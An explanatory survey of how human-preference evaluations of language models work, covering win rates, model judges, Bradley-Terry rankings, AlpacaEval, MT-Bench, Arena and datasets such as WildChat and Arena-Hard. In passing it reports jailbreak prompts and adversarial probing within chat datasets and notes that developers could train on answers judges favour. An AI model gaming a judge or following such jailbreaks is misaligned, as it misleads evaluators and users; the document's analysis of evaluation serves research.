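# Instruction datasets and evaluation suites for measuring human preference in language models

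## What a preference test measures and how its prompts enter the result

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. A script can mark the reply when a prompt has one right answer, but most requests, such as those for a cover letter or an explanation of inflation, have many good answers. For these, developers and researchers compare models by preference. Two models respond to the same prompt, a judge picks the better response, and the picks over a few hundred prompts are combined into a percentage or a ranking.

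The result of a preference test depends on its prompt set, the fixed collection of requests to which every tested model responds. The prompt set, the judge, any reference answers and the scoring rule together make up an evaluation suite. People who read the result usually want to know something broader, such as which model would serve their customers best. Those customers and their requests are the intended use, which the prompt set may represent well or badly.

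### From one prompt to a win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval compares models on a suite of 805 prompts. For each prompt, the tested model and a baseline model, at that time GPT-4 Turbo, both write an answer. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads the prompt and both answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a 60% win rate into 40%.

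Many judges return a plain verdict instead: win, loss or tie. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win, as in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025):

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A model with 400 wins, 200 ties and 200 losses has a win rate of 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 66.7% if ties are left out. Two published win rates are therefore comparable only if both were calculated with the same rule for ties. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes, of which 27.5% were ties, including votes that both responses were bad.

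### The judge

Those votes came from Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Because visitors write the prompts, there is no fixed prompt set. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

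Other tests use paid judges. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried out 34 crowd workers for *AlpacaFarm*, a system for developing training methods cheaply, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Judging one model on 805 prompts cost $242. Simulated annotators, language models instructed to compare responses, did the same work for about a twenty-fifth of the price, which is why most suites now use them.

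A model judge can compare two responses or score a single one, with or without a reference answer. Because a judge may favour whichever response comes first, many suites show each pair in both orders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used a strict version of this, in which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders and any other result is a tie.

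To test whether GPT-4 can stand in for human judges, Zheng and colleagues had it and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, judge responses to the same questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures on the first question of each conversation were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's higher agreement does not show that it was a better judge than a person, because a judge can exceed the human figure just by siding consistently with the majority. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the same response on every prompt. Two people drawn at random then agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

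A fairer test holds one person out and scores that person and the model judge in the same way against the rest of the panel. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes). Overall, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out human, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. People also disagreed with each other. On nearly half of the commit messages, the scores of six raters lay two or more points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap between judge and human was smaller in AlpacaFarm, where the simulated annotators matched the majority of three people 65% of the time and a held-out person did so 66% of the time.

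Agreement rates also don't show what the disagreements are about. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three model judges 500 comparisons from the voting site of the same name, where users compare complete data analyses. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges tended to prefer analyses with more tool calls and generated files. Neither preference is wrong, but a ranking based on user votes measures something different from a ranking based on model judges.

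Preference also differs from correctness, even when people vote. Jung and colleagues looked at 2,143 votes on mathematical questions with a definite answer. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner in 56% of cases, apparently based on the style of the explanation.

### Scoring against a fixed reference model

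Comparing every model with every other takes many more judgements as models are added. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts, which required 173,250 judgements from each judge across 231 pairs of models. Comparing all the models with a single reference model takes about 16,500. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a suite of difficult prompts taken from Arena, both use a single reference model to reduce the number of judgements.

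Comparing every model with a single reference can make the ranking less informative. When OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, served as the reference, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts don't help rank the other 21 models, since all of them lost. A mid-ranked reference separates the models better. A reference may also be much stronger at some tasks than at others, so a tested model's win rate reflects the reference's weaknesses as well as the model's own merits.

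### The Bradley-Terry model

On Arena there is no common reference, and some pairs of models meet far more often than others. A model that has mostly faced weak opponents will have a flattering raw win rate. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking players from paired contests, corrects for this. It gives each language model i a strength s_i, and the probability that i beats j is

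P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, then A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly. Analysts fit the strengths by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so analysts fix one strength at zero or make them all sum to zero.

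Leaderboards then convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 100-point lead means a win probability of about 64%. Arena began with Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the contests, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once. The classic Bradley-Terry model does not handle ties, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) points out, so analysts drop them or use a weighted version. Anyone with a file of votes can run the calculation with Arena-Rank, LMArena's open-source package.

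The strengths are estimates, so small differences in rank mean little. Arena therefore reports a rank spread, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A table in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) lists o3 second on Arena data, with a spread of 2 to 7.

A deeper limitation is that each model gets one strength for all prompts. If A is better at code and B at poetry, their fitted strengths depend on what share of the prompts ask for code. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead lets the ranking vary with the prompt's category.

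### Rank correlation

Researchers often defend a cheap suite by showing that it orders models much as human voters do. The measure is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's version uses the difference d between a model's two ranks. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes the number of pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite order, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If two tests rank five models and differ only in swapping two neighbours, Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8, so anyone reporting a rank correlation should specify which one they used.

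Kendall's τ is the easier figure to interpret because it can be converted into the number of model pairs that two rankings order differently. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared suites with Arena's ranking of 20 models (190 pairs). Arena-Hard had a τ of 0.80, which means it ordered about 19 pairs differently from Arena. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, had a τ of 0.64, or about 34 pairs. The same calculation shows how the choice of reference model can affect a ranking. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the reference changed the order of about 5 of 231 pairs relative to the full comparison, while using o3 changed about 21.

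A suite with a high correlation can still be a weak test. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had similar Spearman correlations, 0.93 and 0.90, but Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87% of model pairs and MT-Bench for only 23%. Li and colleagues call this share separability. A suite with low separability may rank models roughly correctly on average and still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

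### Data for training and data for testing

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests, usually with answers, that developers use to train models to follow instructions or to test how well they do. It becomes part of an evaluation suite only when someone chooses a fixed set of its prompts and adds a judge and a scoring rule. The same requests can be used for training and evaluation, and realistic ones take a lot of work to collect, so one source often supplies both.

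AlpacaFarm took its training data from the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca instruction dataset, using separate portions for imitation, preference judgements and later stages of training, and holding back 2,000 examples for tuning. Its 805 test prompts came from the test portions of five other collections, several of which also have training portions. The link between training and test data can be more direct, as in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a paper on training from preferences that takes the 30 prompts of its pilot win-rate test from the test portion of UltraFeedback, a well-known preference dataset.

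Holding out part of a dataset for testing keeps a model from training on the exact test prompts, provided everyone respects the split. The two portions are still similar, so a model trained on one has practised the topics and phrasing of the other, and may do better there than on requests from elsewhere. If the data is public, the model can end up training on the test prompts themselves. WildChat holds a million real conversations with chatbots, and developers train on it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from the same conversations and arranged with the WildChat team to keep their test tasks out of the public release. Arena also shares conversations with model providers and researchers.

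### The win rate as a weighted average

Dubois and colleagues define AlpacaEval's win rate as an average over prompts drawn from some distribution. Sort those prompts into categories so that each belongs to exactly one, and the average becomes

W = sum of p_k × w_k

Here p_k is the share of the set that falls in category k, and w_k is the model's win rate within that category. Arena's own labels violate the condition that categories do not overlap, since one prompt can count as both "math" and "creative", and the shares then add up to more than one.

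The models and the judge determine w_k, but whoever assembled the prompts determined p_k, so W can change even if both models stay the same.

An invented example shows how far. Model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and on 45% of all others. One prompt set is 57% coding and another is 6% coding, which is about what Lin and colleagues counted in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. A's win rates are

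0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 45% = 53.6%

0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 45% = 45.9%

A wins on the first set with about 54% and loses on the second with about 46%. The winner changes when coding prompts make up one third of the set. Adding more prompts would not remove the disagreement. With 5,000 in each set, the sampling error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the two tests would give opposite winners with high confidence. Each result would be correct for its own prompts, and which one applies to a given company depends on how much of its users' work is coding.

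The formula also implies that a model that wins in every category wins under any weights, because W always lies between the lowest and highest w_k. Zheng and colleagues reported average win rates for four 2023 models in eight categories, and the order was the same in all eight: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-13B. Reweighting those categories could not have changed the order, but it could have changed the size of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, which ranged from about 1 point in coding to 24 in science and technology.

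Models closer in strength rank less consistently across types of prompt. In the 2025 Arena votes that Jung and colleagues studied, none of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Such prompts were rare on the site, so those results had little effect on the overall ranking. A Bradley-Terry ranking has no exact equivalent of the formula for W, but the prompts affect it in much the same way. Arena's published method weights votes to correct for how often each pair of models was compared, but not for what visitors asked about.

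Anyone running or judging a preference test should first find out who wrote or collected the prompts and how. The next step is to check whether the prompts cover the intended use, and then to measure how much the ranking changes when the prompts change. Combining several suites makes sense only after these checks, since suites with the same gap in coverage will agree because of that gap. The last step is to look for errors that all the suites share, which averaging the results does not remove.

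## Test prompts written or compiled by researchers

In 2022 and 2023, researchers building chatbots needed prompts to test them on, and most had no records of real conversations they could publish. Some wrote prompts themselves, some asked crowdworkers or volunteers to write them, and some combined what others had released. Two widely used evaluation suites, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, came out of this work. AlpacaEval combines prompts from five earlier collections, while all or nearly all of the questions in MT-Bench were new.

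### Who wrote the prompts

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, trained GPT-3 on instructions it had generated itself. They first tested the result on a benchmark of tasks from language research, many of which involve sorting texts into classes. To get closer to practical use, some of the authors wrote 252 new prompts. They listed areas where a language model might help, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, then wrote instructions for each area, most of them with a text or other input to work on. The tasks include writing a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews and translating a sentence of first-order logic into plain English.

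Wang and colleagues thought that ordinary crowdworkers could not judge many of these tasks, so two of the prompt writers rated the responses on a four-level scale, without seeing which model had produced each one. Even these raters agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.58. Kappa rose to 0.75 when the only question was whether a response was acceptable.

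In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe collecting Anthropic's helpfulness data to train models and setting aside 5% for testing. They told crowdworkers to ask Anthropic's models for help or advice, or give them a task, in open-ended conversations, and to pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. AlpacaEval includes prompts from this data, such as "How do I detail a car?" and "Who is Larry Page?", according to the source labels in a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

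More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to Open Assistant, a public project to collect training conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how they used a web app to write opening prompts, write replies as either the user or the assistant, label both, and rank the replies. The volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset, and some seem to have been testing the assistant or having fun. Their prompts include "Are you as capable as ChatGPT?", a request to implement a sorting algorithm in the proof language Lean 4, and a nonsense multiple-choice question about which elbows are wettest.

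The Vicuna and Koala prompts are named after two chatbots from 2023. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) describes both as sets that the chatbots' developers used to test their own models. The Vicuna questions are tidy and often follow a pattern. One asks "How many snowflakes fall during a typical winter?", another how many songs people have ever recorded, and both end with the same request for step-by-step reasoning.

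Koala is the only one of these collections that seems to contain real user queries, meaning requests from people who wanted the answer for themselves. One prompt is a question about computer architecture "for 6 marks", as if copied from a homework sheet. Another asks what mcma, an old program for use with the file-sharing software WinMX, does and what its name stands for. Many of the prompts lack capitals or punctuation. Lin and colleagues class AlpacaEval as a whole as the work of experts or crowdworkers, but these prompts read as if ordinary users typed them and the developers then selected them. The Anthropic crowdworkers are a borderline case because they chose their own topics but were paid to ask.

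### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues, who also developed Vicuna, built MT-Bench because existing benchmarks could not distinguish a chatbot from the untuned model it was built on, although users strongly preferred the chatbot. They chose eight categories they considered common in real use: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They wrote ten questions by hand for each category, aiming to make them hard enough to separate models.

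Every question has a follow-up. A writing question starts with "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii" and continues with "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." A mathematics question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The follow-up asks for an x such that f(x) = 0, so a model that answered the first part correctly can reuse that result and answer x = 2.

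The follow-ups are the same for every model, but each model's input also includes its own first answer. The second half of the test therefore differs slightly between models, since a model that wrote a weak blog post has to start from that post when rewriting it.

The model judge often made mistakes on questions with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. A preference test that includes mathematics or coding prompts should therefore have reference answers for them.

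MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a win rate for a single category is very rough, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Not all of its questions are new. The Hawaii prompt appears word for word among the Vicuna questions, which AlpacaEval includes, so the two sets share at least one prompt as well as part of their origin.

### How five sources became AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted AlpacaFarm's test prompts to resemble real requests. They had requests from a public demo of Alpaca, a small chatbot from Stanford, but could not publish them for privacy reasons. Instead, they combined prompts from five public sources into a set of 805, using the demo requests as a guide.

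| Source | Origin of the prompts | Number | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Authors of the paper | 252 | 31% | "Come up with words that rhyme with the given word." |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 188 | 23% | "What is a Dyson Sphere?" |
| Koala | Probably ordinary users, selected by Koala's developers | 156 | 19% | "Digital transformation project plan example" |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | Paid crowdworkers | 129 | 16% | "Why is kobe beef so damn expensive?" |
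| Vicuna | Assembled by Vicuna's developers | 80 | 10% | "How can I improve my time management skills?" |

Each prompt counts equally, so these shares are the five sources' weights in the final win rate. AlpacaFarm included all 252 Self-Instruct prompts, so that source's weight depends on how many prompts a few researchers happened to write in 2022.

AlpacaEval uses the same 805 requests as AlpacaFarm, with small changes described on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, a copy of the project's documentation. About a quarter of the prompts, all from Self-Instruct, had separate fields for the instruction and its input, which AlpacaEval merges. It also raises the limit on response length from 300 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and uses new, longer reference answers. Scores from AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval are therefore not comparable, even on prompts with unchanged wording.

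### The check against a public demo

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the combined set could stand in for real requests. They picked 200 instructions by hand from the demo records, leaving out toxic or unsafe requests, requests with personal information, and questions about the chatbot itself. Eleven systems, from an untuned LLaMA 7B to GPT-4, answered both the 200 private instructions and the 805 public ones. On each set, a pool of 13 simulated annotators compared every system's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

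The two sets of win rates were closely correlated, with a linear fit explaining 97% of the variation (r² = 0.97). This is good evidence that the public set could replace the demo requests for the comparisons AlpacaFarm had to make.

The r² of 0.97 is weaker evidence that the two sets agree on similar models. The systems' win rates on the public set differed widely, with LLaMA 7B at 11% and GPT-4 at 79%. With such a range, r² is high as long as the two sets agree on which systems are poor, middling and excellent. The win rates in the paper have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the unexplained 3% of the variance corresponds to typical deviations of nearly 3 points (16 × √0.03 ≈ 2.8). Sampling error on 200 prompts could account for deviations of this size, but some of the trained models in the paper were much closer together, such as two with win rates of 36.7% and 36.6%. The check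 gives no sign that the two sets disagree, but it was too small to rule out disagreements of a few points.

The same simulated annotators also judged the responses to both the demo requests and the public prompts. If they favoured long answers, for example, they would do so on both, and the two sets of win rates would still match. AlpacaFarm separately compares its annotators' rankings with those from human judges, but that comparison does not test the choice of prompts.

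Dubois and colleagues point out that the instructions, including those from the demo, were relatively simple and single-turn. The demo's users were people trying out a small research model in 2023, not a sample of chatbot users in general, and what people ask depends on what they think the model can do. The result therefore doesn't apply to long documents, extended conversations or professional programming.

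### Whether combining the sources helped

Dubois and colleagues write that combining datasets was important for matching real interactions. This is plausible, because five collections with different authors cover more kinds of request than one, but they do not show it. They do not compare any single source with the demo in the main text or the appendices, and the r² of 0.97 is for the full set of 805 prompts. The Koala prompts alone might have matched the demo just as well, or Self-Instruct alone might have done much worse.

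Two later analyses examine the sources individually, though neither uses the demo. The AlpacaEval developers took 80 prompts from each source and tested how well they separated pairs of models. Self-Instruct did worst, and the documentation on PyPI suggests that one could drop it, even though it supplies more prompts than any other source. The developers did not establish why it did worst. They also warn against choosing prompts only because they separate models, since an unnatural set could rank the models in the wrong order, and a researcher could pick whichever prompts support a favoured result.

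In the other analysis, *HELM Instruct*, Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the same five sources, plus a second Anthropic dataset and a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts. Two groups of crowdworkers and two model judges rated every response from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness. GPT-4 had the highest average rating in 16 of the 28 combinations of source and judge. A lead in the overall average can therefore hide many settings in which a different model comes first. Because both the source and the judge vary, the count does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

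### Strengths and failures of such sets

Prompt sets of this kind are quick and cheap to use. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, a run takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10 in fees for the judge, a small fraction of what AlpacaFarm paid its crowdworkers. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model in a week can therefore test them all. Because the prompts are public, readers can inspect them all and other teams can repeat the test on the same requests. The AlpacaEval project has also published more than 17,000 human judgements on its prompts, so others can test a new model judge without paying for new votes.

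The most serious weakness is that many prompts are easy. Lin and colleagues cite "What is the capital of Australia?" from AlpacaEval and report that its prompts average 165 characters, about two lines of text. When both models answer such a question correctly, the judge can only choose between them on wording, length or layout. According to the documentation, the prompts may not represent advanced use, which probably makes the best commercial models look closer to open ones than they are.

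Easy prompts also led to saturation, the point at which scores are so high that they no longer separate the best models. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 beat the reference model on 95.3% of prompts, which left less than five points for anything better. Version 2.0 replaced the reference, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo. This brought the scores down and made room at the top, but the questions remained as easy as before. (A later correction for response length changed how the win rate is calculated, again with the same prompts.)

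Repetition affects scores less. Lin and colleagues counted more than 20 requests for recipes in AlpacaEval. Two of those from the Anthropic data open with the same 32 words about hosting guests at home, then one asks for a Georgian dish and the other for a Latvian one. The same crowdworker probably wrote both, since about 20 people wrote most of that dataset. Still, 20 prompts are only 2.5% of the set, so a model that won all of them would score 2.5 points higher than one that lost them all and did equally well on the rest.

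Some prompts ask for things a text-only model cannot provide. One Self-Instruct prompt requests links to Spotify playlists that match a mood, and another wants sentences from sources such as the Guardian that contain an exact phrase. A model without web access can only decline or make something up, and a judge who doesn't check the links may reward the made-up answer. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Anyone reusing these sets should remove such prompts or give every model the same web access.

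Leakage, the use of test prompts in training, was already a concern when the oldest of these sets was new. Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's later models out of their comparison on the older research benchmark because those models had probably been trained on its test data. Their 252 new prompts avoided this problem until the team published them. All 805 AlpacaEval prompts have been online since 2023, with reference answers and the outputs of many models.

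Most of these prompts have no single right answer to memorise, so leaked prompts raise scores less than leaked exam questions would. A developer can still train on the prompts directly, or on answers that the judge is known to rate highly. Training and test data are most closely linked in Open Assistant and the Anthropic data, which are mainly training datasets with a small test portion. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about a model whose training data is secret.

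### Where AlpacaEval and MT-Bench stand in 2026

The results that made these suites known come from 2023 models, such as GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and the first Claude, and the differences between those models were large. The AlpacaEval documentation reports that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models in an early leaderboard. Win rates on that leaderboard ranged from 15% to 95%, so the finding offers little guidance for comparing two strong models today.

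AlpacaEval still runs, but its developers appear to have stopped maintaining it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change to the project's code as 27 December 2024. In 2026, the *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page on Beam, a site that tracks AI tools, gave the last change as a year old and marked the project "stale". The evaluation toolkit EvalScope still offers the prompts with answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so new results will keep appearing. Researchers also still use older collections. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a paper on training models with instructions they generate themselves, tested its models on the 252 Self-Instruct prompts, and its authors rated the responses on the same four-level scale.

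There is less evidence about whether MT-Bench is still used. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on using models as judges, cites it as one of the projects that established the method, which is a sign of its place in the literature rather than of current use. MT-Bench's low separability was already a problem in 2024, and models have become much stronger since.

By default, AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model with GPT-4 Turbo and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The method began in AlpacaFarm, which assumed a judge much more powerful than the models under test, but current models are stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. Users can switch to a newer judge and reference model, but their scores will then not be comparable with the published leaderboard, and the prompts will be just as easy. The suite can still detect a training run that has gone badly wrong. Even when the suite was new, its developers advised against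 relying on it to decide whether to release a model.

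## Test prompts taken from real conversations

Researchers who write test prompts have to guess what people want from a chatbot. They can instead run a free chatbot, record what visitors type, and pick test prompts from the records. Arena's vote data, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are three large public collections of such records. All three contain greetings, duplicates and attempts to make a model break its rules. Arena-Hard and WildBench, two test suites built from these records, therefore exclude nearly all of the original prompts, and their selection rules also affect the results.

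### How Arena collects prompts and votes

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS, a collaboration between five universities, opened the site in spring 2023. Chiang and colleagues gave visitors no sample prompts because they wanted varied requests. They asked visitors to choose between two responses rather than score them, because thousands of strangers would not apply a grading scale the same way. The site doesn't pay visitors but gives them free access to dozens of models, and in return they agree that it may publish their conversations.

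By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Consistent with this, voting spiked when the site added models or updated its leaderboard. They also warned that requests on a chat website may differ from those in commercial products or specialised fields.

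The votes held up fairly well when Berkeley graduate students rejudged a random sample, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These oversights seem to help weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the votes, but in 87% of one student's judgements and 89% of the other's.

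In May 2025 the site began to let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models answer next, and both see the winning response as part of the conversation. About 30% of votes came from such continuations, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Gemini models did worse in them than in opening votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, so the new feature shifted scores even though the models stayed the same.

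That article accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025. This release is a better starting point for a new prompt set than the 33,000 the team released in 2023. Slightly more than half of the 2025 prompts are in English, and about a quarter involve code.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena, the company behind the site, announced that it raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. AI developers pay for comparisons of their models, according to *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a profile by the investment research site Sacra. The profile reports 82 million votes in total and 10 million visitors a month in mid-2026. Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, and Arena adds a version to the public ranking only if the developer decides to release it.

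Arena now suggests tasks to its visitors. In November 2026 its home page listed six, including a landing page, a browser game and an online shop, and all six involved building a website or an app. If many visitors accept these suggestions, their prompts will be weaker evidence of what people want from a model when they choose tasks themselves.

Arena now has separate rankings, or boards, for text, web development, search, documents, images, video and agents (models that use tools to complete tasks in many steps). Their order can differ a good deal. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives these scores for 16–22 November:

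| Board | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1st, 1,527 | 7th, 1,503 |
| Front-end development (the visible part of websites) | 4th, 1,769 | 1st, 1,824 |

By the Elo formula, voters should prefer Gemini to Claude in about 53% of comparisons on the overall leaderboard, but Claude to Gemini in about 58% on the front-end leaderboard. The comparison is not exact, because Claude ran at slightly different effort settings on the two leaderboards. Still, a buyer who used only the overall leaderboard to choose a model for building websites would pick Gemini, the model voters like less for that work.

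The agent board works without pairwise votes. Each user gives jobs to a single agent, and Arena assigns the agent's main model at random. Arena launched the board with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success;
- whether the user's praise outnumbers the complaints;
- whether the agent carries out corrections to the user's satisfaction;
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command;
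- whether it tries to use tools that do not exist.

A model's score is the average difference across the signals between its sessions and those of a randomly drawn model. Random assignment is essential because users who chose their own model might give the hardest jobs to the strongest ones, making those look worse than they are. On 18 November 2026 Arena introduced a revised score, the Agent Arena Index, which it says still relies on sessions with a single agent. Claude Fable 5.2 also led the agent board that week.

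Some newer arenas collect votes from people in a particular profession. Sun and colleagues mention Copilot Arena, which compares code completions inside programmers' editors, and SciArena, which compares answers to questions about scientific literature. Copilot Arena's voters are already writing code when the comparison appears, so they have less reason to invent a test question.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

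*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released one million conversations recorded from April to August 2023 on the Arena website and its forerunner, a demo of Vicuna. Visitors could compare two models or chat with one, and the dataset includes both kinds of conversation but not the visitors' votes. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model.

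The team kept low-quality and repeated prompts to show what such a site receives. Scripts may have submitted some of them in bulk. When the team sorted a sample into 20 topics, two contained many near-identical prompts built from the same template. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users "probe and compare models", with an unusually large share of adversarial and explicit prompts near the start.

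*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered the public free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face. Users needed no account but had to agree to have their chats published. They weren't asked to vote on responses, so they probably had less reason to test the model and more reason to get something done. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help or creative writing, and 7% with a request for code.

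| | Arena votes | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 – January 2024 | April – August 2023 | April 2023 – May 2024 |
| Conversations | 243,329 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users (for the last two, internet addresses) | 90,051 | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| English | 77% of conversations | 78% of turns | 53% of turns |
| Average prompt length in tokens | 95 | 70 | 296 |
| Average number of turns | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

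WildChat's prompts are on average about four times as long as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, though a few very long ones raise the average. Its users are also atypical, with about 30% of the data coming from Russia, China and Hong Kong, possibly because people there had trouble reaching ChatGPT directly. A few users account for much of the unusual traffic. For example, one jailbreak, a ready-made prompt for getting around a model's safety rules, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Ten percent of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters, and most of those flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual.

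*WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both datasets, shows that WildChat has a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M has one of chemistry questions. Few researchers writing a general test set would think to include the Midjourney requests.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the data to July 2025, but a random sample from the full release could contain a large share of automated requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations and addresses, and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational traffic.

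### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Zheng and colleagues had already tried a simple filter on Arena prompts in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it would test a model, then looked at how users had voted. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of 50 top-rated prompts but on only 22% of 50 bottom-rated ones. They then picked the 200 prompts that three models rated 9 or higher.

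Li and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic procedure, BenchBuilder, and used it to make Arena-Hard:

1. They took 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and everything not in English.
2. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the embeddings into about 4,000 topics.
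3. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics with an average below 5. More than 500 topics remained.
5. They chose 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each, 500 in all.

GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt from zero to seven. "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, a question about who was US president in 1975 got four, a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane got six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in a video got seven. To check the scoring, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority label from three other models, and the two matched 86% of the time. The whole procedure cost about $500.

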